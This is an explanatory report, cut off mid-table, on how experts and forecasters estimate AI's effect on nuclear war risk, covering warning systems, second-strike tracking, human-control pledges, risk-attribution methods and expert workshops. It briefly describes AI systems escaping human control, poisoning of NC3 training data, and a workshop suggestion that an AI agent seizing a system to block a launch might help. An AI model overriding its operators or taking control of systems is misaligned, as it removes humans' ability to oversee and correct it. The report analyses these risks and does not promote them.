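# Expert and forecaster estimates of how advanced AI changes the probability of nuclear war

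## How AI could make nuclear war more or less likely

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. No state has used one in war since 1945. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have increasingly studied whether artificial intelligence (AI) changes the chance that a state will do so again. Most of this work describes mechanisms, some that raise the risk and others that lower it, but few researchers estimate by how much.

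### Deterrence, warning and the alarm of September 1983

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh any gain from the attack. Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile land-based missile launchers exist largely to provide this ability, because an attacker cannot destroy weapons it cannot find. If both sides trust their second strike, neither gains by shooting first or has to hurry, a condition strategists call strategic stability. War is still possible under these conditions, as the political scientist Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but it should happen only if somebody deliberately chooses it.

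Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a launch. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American procedure. When one sensor system, such as a satellite that detects hot exhaust, registers a possible missile, operators hold a first conference and investigate. If a second system, such as radar, corroborates the signal, they hold another to assess the threat. A third conference, with the president and the secretary of defense, takes place only if that assessment is high-confidence. The two must then decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response. They have at most half an hour if the missile comes from another continent, and effectively no time if it comes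 from a submarine close by. Barrett and colleagues also assume that the United States and Russia want evidence from both satellites and radar in calm periods but accept evidence from only one in a crisis, which gives them more time to respond but lets more false alarms through.

One such alarm came in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and he knew the system was new and little tested (Messmer 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). He reported a malfunction. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, and Petrov received a reprimand for breaking protocol. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That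 is hard to judge, because his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. The Soviet software did not use machine learning, the kind of AI that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote. Writers on AI still return to the case because the safeguard that worked was a person who had reasons to doubt the computer.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three ways a nuclear war could begin. Accidental use, which includes unauthorised launches, happens when safeguards or control procedures fail and a weapon launches or explodes without direction from leaders. Inadvertent use happens when a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. Deliberate use is a first attack that leaders choose based on accurate information. A Soviet launch in response to Petrov's false alarm would have been inadvertent use.

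These definitions don't cover a case that matters for AI. A leader who strikes first because a forged message points to an attack tomorrow does not believe that missiles are already in the air, but is not acting on accurate information either. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* defines inadvertent war more broadly, to include wars that start when a state misreads an event as a provocation. A war started by a forged message fits that category best.

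### Seven channels

A channel is a causal route by which AI raises or lowers the chance of nuclear use. Some modellers assign a probability to each channel. This report gives the arguments before the probabilities because people often cite the same technology as a reason for both higher and lower risk.

Petrov's case is closest to the channel of early warning and decision support, in which software sorts sensor data and suggests what they show or how to respond. The danger is inadvertent use. There is no large record of real nuclear attacks on which to train a model, so developers would have to simulate them, and Horowitz notes that this raises the chance of a hidden flaw. Operators may also defer to the machine too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. But Messmer argues that a model that recognises patterns faster than people do could give leaders more time to decide and to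 calm a crisis, and Horowitz adds that algorithms may prevent some of the mistakes that tired warning crews make. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports the opposite worry from Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, who expects fast processing to leave too little time for deliberation. Both could be right, because faster detection gives officials extra minutes at the start, and the result depends on whether they use them to think or plan a quicker response around them.

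AI could also help a state find the forces its rival needs for a second strike. Horowitz describes drones that keep watch on mobile launchers, seabed sensors at the narrow passages that submarines must cross, and algorithms that combine the data almost instantly. A state that feared losing its retaliatory force might fire first in a crisis, and one that felt able to destroy a rival's force might be tempted to. Both would be deliberate use, but a frightened state might also choose to launch on weaker evidence of an attack, which makes inadvertent use more likely. The technical case for this channel is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker would have to track nearly all of a country's launchers simultaneously and hit them before they moved. At sea, small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably, and progress in AI does not by itself improve batteries.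 But the fear of such an attack may be enough to raise the risk, since a government acts on what it believes about its own vulnerability. AI could also make forces harder to destroy. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), written for the US State Department, includes the survivability of nuclear forces among the things that AI might improve.

A cyberattack on NC3 could lead to any of the three kinds of use. Intruders might plant a false warning, defeat the safeguards on a launcher, or blind a state's sensors in a way that looks like the start of an attack. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, calls an attack on warning and command systems a prescription for global disaster. AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. If NC3 contains AI, an adversary can also tamper with the training data so that the system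 ignores certain threats. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that such tampering might stay hidden until a crisis. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair the weaknesses first. Whether they do depends as much on maintenance as on technology, and secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that current AI systems generate realistic synthetic media. A convincing fake of a leader's order or of a strike could reach a government when it has the least time to verify it. Years before such tools existed, Barrett and colleagues noted that third parties have various ways to raise tension between two nuclear powers, and that a tense government is more likely to mistake an innocent event for an attack. Fabricated information therefore raises the odds of inadvertent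 nuclear use even if no leader believes any particular forgery. McDonnell and colleagues see some room for AI to help de-escalate a crisis.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by speeding up conventional war. Armed forces want AI partly so they can act faster than an opponent, and Horowitz suggests that a state which fears losing within hours may loosen its nuclear controls. It might adopt launch on warning, which raises the risk of inadvertent use, or give commanders advance authority to fire, which raises the risk of unauthorised launch. Acton (2018) adds that, even without AI, a state could mistake a conventional attack for an attempt to disarm it, because China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on targets that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons would bring a further risk of accident, because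 nobody on board could step in. Horowitz counters that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and short deadlines, and that a state with few weapons might feel safer if uncrewed vehicles could keep some of them at sea or in the air for months.

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI affects almost only the risk of deliberate nuclear use. If a government believed that an opponent's AI would soon let it disarm or dominate everyone else, it might prefer war now to submission later. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and that belief could be dangerous even if it is false. McDonnell and colleagues attribute the danger to the difficulty of measuring how AI changes the military balance, which leaves leaders to guess. A secure second-strike capability reduces this danger, because a state that can still retaliate has less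 to fear from a rival's lead. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether submarines and mobile missiles could survive a first strike.

The last channel is that AI systems might act against their operators' wishes. The Federation of American Scientists describes a school of thought that expects AI systems to become powerful enough to escape human control and so become threats themselves. Such a system could cause accidental nuclear use if it reached launch controls, or inadvertent use if it corrupted the information leaders see. A state might also strike deliberately to stop a rival's system that it believed was out of control. This channel has no obvious stabilising effect, and how much weight it deserves depends on how capable and independent one expects AI to become.

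McDonnell and colleagues reviewed a similar range of mechanisms. In five areas, including missile defence and the performance of non-nuclear forces, they declined to say whether AI raises or lowers the risk, because that depends on who uses it and for what. Horowitz predicts that the more a state trusts its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. He also expects the danger to vary over time, because users tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, and mistakes from overconfidence cluster in the early period. He concedes that no empirical evidence yet exists to settle the dispute.

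### What states have disclosed and promised

The lack of evidence is partly due to secrecy. Nuclear forces have used automation for decades. By most accounts the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the general staff did not respond, although experts disagree about whether it ever fully entered service. Little is public about machine learning in today's NC3. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has stressed data integration and decision support in Senate testimony on modernising NC3. Mennesson and Harjani find the nuclear-armed states consistently reluctant to give details.

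Those states have been more willing to make promises. In 2022 the US Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use, and France and Britain have similar policies. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China had never made such a statement before (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024).

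A year later most governments tried to make this a general principle. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, demanded human control and oversight of all NC3 that includes AI, and urged nuclear powers to publish policies that bar such systems from starting a launch decision by themselves. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Four of these nine states had already endorsed human control, so these votes should not be read as a rejection of it. Mennesson and Harjani report that the American, British and French governments objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for NC3, and that Russia wanted the nuclear powers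 to discuss the matter among themselves first. The Western objection suggests that the three governments want to keep the option of using AI in NC3.

Diplomatic language on AI became broader and vaguer in 2026. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI (Arms Control Association, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, 2026). In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, as quoted by AsiaOne, did not mention nuclear weapons (*Trump, Xi agreed that military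 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), and neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On 4 December the 75 states committed to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control, but all nine nuclear powers stayed away from the meeting (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

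Most of these pledges concern the decision to launch, not the early warning and analysis that come before it. A president who personally ordered a launch because of false information from software would still have kept a pledge of human control. Human involvement also does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Messmer notes that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 with people in the loop. Whether governments extend or drop their pledges can be observed, so it is a natural subject for forecasts.

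### Who makes the estimates

Any estimate of AI's effect on the probability of nuclear war has to rely on judgment, because there has never been a nuclear war between two armed states and so little is known about NC3. Four groups have made such estimates. Nuclear specialists, including former officials, officers and academics, know the weapons and doctrines but may not follow AI closely. AI researchers understand the technology but may know less about nuclear weapons and doctrines. Superforecasters are generalists who made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, and they have more experience with probabilities than knowledge of either field. Risk modellers break a war down into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results, often using figures from the other three groups.

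Experts' and forecasters' estimates tend to differ widely, so researchers usually publish the median, which is the middle one when the estimates are put in order. If seven people put the yearly chance of some event at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 40 per cent, the median is 1 per cent. The average is about 7 per cent, mostly because of the one estimate of 40. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the estimates (here roughly 0.2 to 5 per cent), measures how much the respondents disagree, but not how wrong they might all be. If they share a mistaken assumption about AI, the range can be narrow even when the median is wrong.

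## What it means to say that AI accounts for part of the risk

A forecast of nuclear war does not by itself show how much of the risk comes from AI. Forecasters can attribute a war to AI in three senses, and the same beliefs can produce a very different percentage for each. The involvement share is the part of the risk from wars in which AI is somewhere in the causal chain. The gross caused share is the part from wars that would not have happened without AI. The net AI-attributable share also accounts for the wars AI prevents, so it measures how much AI changes the total risk. "AI-attributable share" on its own means the net share.

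### One forecast, three answers

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a nuclear war before some fixed date at 6 per cent. Out of 100 equally likely futures, six would then contain a war. Suppose also that AI is involved in three of those six. In one, AI warning software reports missiles that do not exist, and leaders who would otherwise have kept the peace launch their own. In the other two, commanders use AI to choose targets in a conventional war that would have turned nuclear anyway. The involvement share counts all three wars, so it is 50 per cent. The gross caused share counts only the war that would not have happened without AI, so it is one in six, or 17 per cent.

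The net share needs one more number, the probability of nuclear war without AI:

net AI-attributable share = (risk with AI − risk without AI) ÷ risk with AI

If AI prevents no wars, five of the 100 futures still contain a war without AI, so the risk without AI is 5 per cent and AI's net share of the risk is (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or 17 per cent. Suppose instead that one of the 94 peaceful futures is peaceful only because an AI system recognised a false alarm in time. Taking AI away then removes one war and adds another, so the risk stays at 6 per cent and the net share is zero. If AI prevents two wars, the net share is negative, meaning that AI makes nuclear war less likely overall.

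| Wars AI prevents, per 100 futures | Risk with AI | Risk without AI | Involvement share | Gross caused share | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 5% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% | 50% | 17% | −17% |

Statisticians have studied the gap between the gross and net shares in work on the probability that a cause was necessary for an outcome. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) proves that the two shares are equal if the cause never prevents the outcome and nothing else distorts the comparison between cases with and without the cause. The first condition probably fails for AI and nuclear war, because most of the ways AI could start a war could also help prevent one.

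If AI also prevents some wars, the net share is only a minimum for the gross share. The net share equals 1 − 1/relative risk, where the relative risk is the risk with AI divided by the risk without it. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that a relative risk of 2 or more means that the cause was necessary in at least half of the cases, but the fraction can exceed half even when the relative risk is lower. For rare events, the risks with and without AI set no useful upper limit on the gross share. If both risks are 6 per cent, then in 100 cases AI may have caused none of the six wars, or it may have caused all six and prevented six others.

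More detail narrows that range. Suppose AI raises the risk of war between one pair of rivals from 1 to 3 per cent and lowers it between another pair from 5 to 3 per cent. Ignoring the small chance of both wars, the total is 6 per cent with or without AI, so the net share is zero. But AI must have caused at least two of the six points, so the gross share is at least 33 per cent. A government needs only the net figure to judge whether the world would be safer without AI, but it also needs the gross figure if it hopes to restrict the dangerous uses and keep the helpful ones.

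The gap between involvement and gross causation has a close parallel in epidemiology. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, distinguish "etiologic" cases of a disease, in which an exposure helped to cause the illness when it occurred, from the subset of "excess" cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. In their hypothetical study, 100 people have a certain gene deletion and 100 otherwise identical people do not. After 12 years, five people in the first group and three in the second have liver cancer. The deletion helped to cause three of the five cancers, but one of those three patients would have developed the disease within the 12 years anyway, through alcohol and hepatitis C. The deletion therefore contributed to 60 per cent of the cases in the first group and was necessary for 40 per cent.

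That patient's case shows why the end date of a forecast matters. If AI moves a war forward from 2050 to 2040, the war counts as caused by AI in a forecast that ends in 2045, but not in one that ends in 2100, because it would have happened by then anyway.

Involvement is an even looser standard than Gatto and Campbell's etiologic cases, since AI can be present in a chain of events without contributing to the outcome. Once most military staffs use AI for routine work, the involvement share will approach 100 per cent even if AI never changes whether a war occurs. Radio is already used in nearly every military crisis, but few people would call it the cause.

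### Compared with what?

"Without AI" can mean a world in which no state or company uses AI, one in which AI stays at today's level, or one in which it improves slowly. If the forecaster who expects a 6 per cent risk puts the risk in these worlds at 5, 5.4 and 5.7 per cent, the net share is 17 per cent against no AI, 10 per cent against AI frozen at today's level, and 5 per cent against slow progress. All three shares are correct, but the first includes every effect of AI on the risk and the last includes only the effect of faster progress.

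The order may differ between forecasters. One who shares Horowitz's view that overconfidence comes early could think freezing AI now is more dangerous than letting it mature. "Today's level" also needs a date, because a forecaster who froze AI in the summer of 2022 would leave out much more progress than one who froze it at the end of 2026.

Epidemiologists make the same kind of comparison when they calculate an attributable fraction, the share of disease that would disappear if a risk factor were removed. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a paper on smoking in Canada, defines the fraction relative to "some alternative exposure scenario". For tobacco, the alternative is often a population of non-smokers, but it could also be one that smokes less.

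The share of risk attributed to AI depends as much on how AI is defined as on the alternative it is compared with. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that broadening the definition of a risk factor raises the fraction whenever the newly included people have a higher risk than those still outside it. In an extreme case, one could call being older than 15 a risk factor for breast cancer and attribute 100 per cent of cases to it, which would reveal nothing about causes. Similarly, if "AI" covers any software that interprets warning data, it includes the Soviet system behind Petrov's false alarm, and AI's share of the risk rises even though no one has learned anything about machine learning.

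Levine's main objection is that the fraction has little practical meaning unless someone can name an intervention that would remove the risk factor and change nothing else. Reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect deaths differently from reducing it through liposuction, so "deaths due to obesity" has no single value. Nobody can remove AI from the world either. Governments could keep it out of NC3, but that would do nothing about submarine tracking or forged messages. If only one state gave up military AI, it might fear its rivals more, and the risk could rise. A share calculated by comparison with a world without AI is therefore a poor guide to what any particular restriction would achieve, although it can still describe how much AI matters.

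### Why shares can add up to more than 100 per cent

Suppose a war would happen only if there were a crisis over Taiwan, a false alarm from AI software, and a policy of launching on warning. Removing any one of these would prevent the war, so each accounts for 100 per cent of it, and the three shares add up to 300 per cent.

Levine notes that attributable fractions for separate exposures usually sum to more than 100 per cent, because doctors can attribute the same heart attack to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. In the Canadian smoking analysis, the overlap is among tobacco, inactivity and poor diet. So if AI accounts for 40 per cent of nuclear war risk, other causes may still account for far more than 60 per cent. Hostility between Russia and NATO, for example, could also account for all of the wars attributed to AI.

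Shares can also sum to less than 100 per cent. If a forged order and a real troop movement would each have been enough to start a war, removing only one would not prevent it, so each has a gross caused share of zero. Gatto and Campbell call this redundancy.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear specialists and superforecasters how far six policies, separately and together, would reduce the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, which they defined as more than 10 million deaths. The specialists' median reductions for the individual policies add up to 94 per cent, but the median reduction for all six together was 50 per cent. Medians need not add up exactly even when effects do, but a gap this wide suggests that respondents expected the policies to overlap, preventing many of the same wars.

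Researchers can force the shares to sum to 100 per cent by asking for a single main cause. Williams and colleagues did this when they asked which pair of adversaries would be the "primary cause" of a catastrophe and had respondents divide 100 per cent among five pairs and an "other" category. This works fairly well for adversaries, since most wars are mainly between two identifiable adversaries. It would work badly for AI, because AI could help start a war between two adversaries and so is not an alternative to them. In the Taiwan example, respondents would have to choose a primary cause from three equally necessary conditions, and their answers would depend mostly on what they took "primary" to mean.

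Other methods divide the credit by rule. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, calculate one total for all causes and split it according to the order in which the causes act. Somebody has to choose that order, and in the Taiwan case AI receives all the credit if the forecaster removes it first and none if the forecaster removes the crisis first. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights for whole combinations of causes, with the weights summing to 100 per cent. The Taiwan war would then be attributed to the combination of crisis, false alarm and launch policy, and nobody would have to say how much of it was due to AI alone.

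### What survey questions measure

Forecasting surveys have mostly asked about the effect of AI, or of other developments, in one of three ways. The simplest is to ask for the probability of a disaster "caused by AI" and divide it by the probability of a disaster from any cause. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, used this wording for disasters that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity. This ratio cannot measure the net share, because it does not count disasters that AI prevents. Whether it measures the gross share or the involvement share depends on how respondents understand "cause".

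Written rules can settle which share respondents should estimate. The tournament's question on nuclear weapons counted the weapons as a cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without their substantial involvement in the preceding year. A similar "but-for" test for AI would point respondents towards the gross share, though the one-year limit would leave out a war that grew from an AI arms race five years earlier.

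Without such a test, people who appear to disagree about the risk can simply be using words differently. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It calculates AI's share of the risk by dividing each respondent's estimate of catastrophic risk from AI by their estimate of catastrophic risk from all sources. Respondents with high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. That is a reason to expect a high share of catastrophes to involve AI, but it does not show that they would fail to happen without it. Respondents with low shares regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right.

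Entanglement also makes categories of disaster overlap. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the 2022 results with the organisers, forecasters listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The same nuclear war could therefore count under both "AI" and "nuclear weapons". The organisers asked for total risk in a separate question, so any double counting does not affect that figure.

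Another form of question is "how would your forecast change if" some event occurred. Williams and colleagues used it for developments that might happen by 2030, such as missile submarines becoming easier to detect. They caution that the answers do not represent causal effects. A respondent might lower a forecast on hearing of an arms control agreement only because it is a sign of better relations. Similarly, a forecaster who learned that Russia had put AI in its warning system might raise the forecast because the decision suggested that Moscow expected a crisis.

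The share of the current risk that an AI development accounts for depends on its probability as well as on how much it would change the forecast. Suppose the forecaster at 6 per cent gives some AI development a 20 per cent chance, and would double the forecast to 12 per cent if it happened. The forecast if it does not happen must then be 4.5 per cent, because 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 6. Even if the whole difference is causal, the development accounts for (6 − 4.5) ÷ 6, or 25 per cent, of the current risk, not the 50 per cent that someone might guess on hearing only that it "doubles the risk".

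For policies, Williams and colleagues instead told respondents to consider only the effects of the policy itself. One of the six policies would have the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France assess the risks of AI in NC3 and agree to a moratorium on the high-risk uses. Answers to this question do measure a net share of the risk, but only relative to a world that has the moratorium and otherwise keeps all its AI.

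The remaining form compares two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute described a slow-progress world, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress world, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If respondents estimate the probability of catastrophe from any cause in each world, the difference reflects the disasters AI prevents as well as those it causes, so this form comes closest to the net share. They must estimate the total risk because the probability of an "AI-related" catastrophe again omits the disasters that AI prevents. But the slow-progress world still contains a good deal of AI, so the comparison captures only the additional effect of rapid progress.

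Two scenarios may differ in more than AI. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* warns against treating a difference between groups as a causal effect, since that reasoning could imply that visits to the doctor cause heart disease. If rapid AI progress makes a country richer and it therefore buys more missiles, the missiles are an effect of AI and the comparison should include them. If hostility between two governments leads them both to race for better AI and to prepare for war, the hostility is not an effect of AI and should be left out, but a respondent imagining the rapid-progress scenario may well include it. A survey can reduce this error by stating which conditions are the same in both scenarios, such as initial relations between the nuclear powers.

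## What workshops of nuclear and AI experts concluded

Most expert judgment about AI and nuclear war comes from workshops. An organiser invites specialists, gives them a question or a scenario, and publishes a summary of the discussion. The summary usually doesn't identify who held which opinion and almost never includes probabilities. These summaries explain why experts worry but give much less information about how worried they are, because organisers seldom ask them.

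### RAND's three workshops in 2017

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, held three workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might make relations between nuclear powers more or less stable by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes each workshop.

Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May. The organisers thought geopolitics easier to predict than AI, so they began with four imagined futures: Russia gains a large lead in strategic weapons, China reaches parity with the United States and Russia, Pakistan forces an Indian army to withdraw by using tactical nuclear weapons, and a collapsing North Korea starts a regional nuclear war. Participants specified each side's weapons and sensors, then looked for uses of AI. They seemed to agree that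 advanced AI would destabilise a standoff, but also proposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

The San Francisco workshop on 25 May had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into groups to discuss, among other things, whether AI could find the forces a rival needs for a second strike. A group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in training neural networks to produce convincing fakes, disagreed because its members thought almost any machine-learning system can be deceived, so a state could trick the software searching for its launchers.

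Fifteen people met in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June, including officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department. Eight worked on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly AI policy. Asked how they would stop a rival from tracking American forces, the participants said they would rather attack its sensors and communications links than its AI. Most doubted that arms control could cover AI, and some thought controlling it would require measures as extreme as interning researchers.

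Participants in the three workshops appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability and so raise the risk of nuclear war, but they disagreed on how and why, even within the same profession. Geist and Lohn sort them into three camps. "Complacents" think the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance are too hard for AI, even in 2040. "Alarmists" think AI will threaten existing forces, or that it has no place in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" care most about whether an adversary can trick the AI, because such trickery could either lower or raise the risk. A state can trust its second strike again if it can fool a rival's tracking software, but it might be tempted to attack if it thinks it can fool a rival's warning software.

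Geist and Lohn also set aside two extreme futures. If AI progress stalled, little would change. If AI became a "superintelligence" that far surpassed people, it would either save or destroy humanity, and nuclear policy would hardly matter. Their conclusions apply to the futures in between, in which AI becomes very capable but still makes mistakes.

#### Tracking missile launchers

Their first detailed case is an attack on mobile missile launchers. Ten minutes after the attacker last sees it, a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 310 square kilometres. Halving the attacking missile's flight time cuts that area to a quarter. In RAND's model, destroying one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton warheads. With accurate cruise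 missiles fired from close by, it takes only one or two warheads. Even conventional weapons could work if they were only a few minutes' flight away.

AI can find a launcher sooner, but it does little to shorten a missile's flight. To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would therefore have to station weapons close to the launchers, and a state that saw this happening might decide to use its missiles before it lost them. Geist and Lohn think that even modest improvements in AI could make a state fear this loss, and that a tracking system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. This is their main reason for expecting AI to strain stability even without a technical breakthrough. Their argument depends on what governments would believe, so the calculation about warheads cannot settle it. The calculation does suggest that rivals could reduce the danger by agreeing to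 keep such weapons at a distance and checking that they had.

More recent RAND work is somewhat encouraging for the side trying to hide. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026) recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI for deception, among other purposes.

#### Advising on escalation

The second case is an AI that advises leaders on whether to escalate but has no connection to the launchers. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect one by 2040, at least for parts of the decision. They expected AI to become better than people at stages of war games, after which commanders would treat its advice as equal or superior to that of human advisers. That trust might be unjustified. The AI would have no real nuclear wars to learn from, although human advisers have the same problem. Adversaries could also hack it,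 corrupt its training data, or move their forces in a pattern chosen to mislead it.

Some participants were convinced that leaders would never let a computer influence nuclear decisions. Others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it, and the split seemed to be generational. Geist and Lohn also saw possible benefits. A proven AI adviser could reduce human error. A government might share the algorithm with its rival so that both knew what would provoke escalation, although the rival could then safely go up to that limit. Participants agreed that the most dangerous period would come just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its weaknesses.

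### How the 2040 horizon looks in 2026

AI became able to give advice much sooner than expected. Geist and Lohn cited the computer game StarCraft as a challenge closer to war than chess or Go, and DeepMind's AlphaStar program reached the game's top rank in 2019. By May 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists, leading AI systems could synthesize large bodies of text and help users plan multi-step operations, though their performance was still uneven.

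It is harder to establish whether nuclear forces use AI in this way. Calabria (2026) judges in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that RAND's forecast "has largely borne out", because the major powers increasingly use AI in nuclear command systems for information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Sorting information for a president is different from advising a president to escalate, and it is not publicly known whether today's NC3 includes AI systems that write text or recommend actions.

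The closest known case comes from outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026). Shortly before the planned operation, officials discovered that the report was wrong (Mehta 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

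Biddle's title overstates the evidence. Stopping a ship is not war, and several more decisions would have had to go wrong before anyone considered nuclear weapons. Governments also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. But the 2026 incident resembles RAND's second case, in which people act on bad advice from a system that controls no weapons.

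The tracking case has changed less because better software does not remove its main obstacles, which are the flight time of missiles and the distance from which an attacker must fire them.

### Later meetings, 2018 to 2026

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held a workshop with the nonprofit Technology for Global Security on 20 and 21 September 2018. Policymakers, scholars, technical experts and company representatives discussed whether AI should change the American approach to nuclear deterrence. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) reports that participants thought AI might let an advanced power disarm a rival with conventional weapons, or at least appear able to, while better missile defences intercepted any surviving missiles. The rival would then have good reason to adopt launch on warning.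 Participants considered the prospect of a real disarming strike premature, but they shared Geist and Lohn's concern about the fear of such a strike.

Some participants replied that others had exaggerated the problem. They argued that data are unreliable, that neural networks make strange mistakes outside a narrow range of conditions, and that nobody can trace how they reach their conclusions. AI has become far more capable since 2018, which weakens part of this objection, but the report about the Chinese ship was still false. Unreliability lowers the risk only if it persuades governments not to use AI. If they use it anyway, its mistakes add to the danger. Gasser and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge the long-term effects definitively.

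The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) covers a one-day unclassified workshop in Washington on 27 February 2025, with 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, paid for it. Participants agreed that using AI for maintenance carried little risk and might do real good. They worried most about using AI for planning, choosing targets and supporting decisions, where real data are scarce and people may have no time to check the output.

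Participants disagreed over whether AI would give leaders more or less time to decide. They noted that governments can gain time without AI, for example by changing doctrine, and said they knew of no official American method for comparing the options. Another suggestion was that an AI agent might take over a system and prevent a launch, a rare description of loss of control as a possible benefit.

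On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. The speakers included General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir took part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) contains the exercise. Its question was how new AI in NC3 would transform stability and deterrence over the next five years. Groups explored four imagined worlds, which differed in how far states had built AI into NC3 and how well international rules governed it:

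| World | AI in NC3 | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread | Strong |
| AI Arms Race | Widespread | None |
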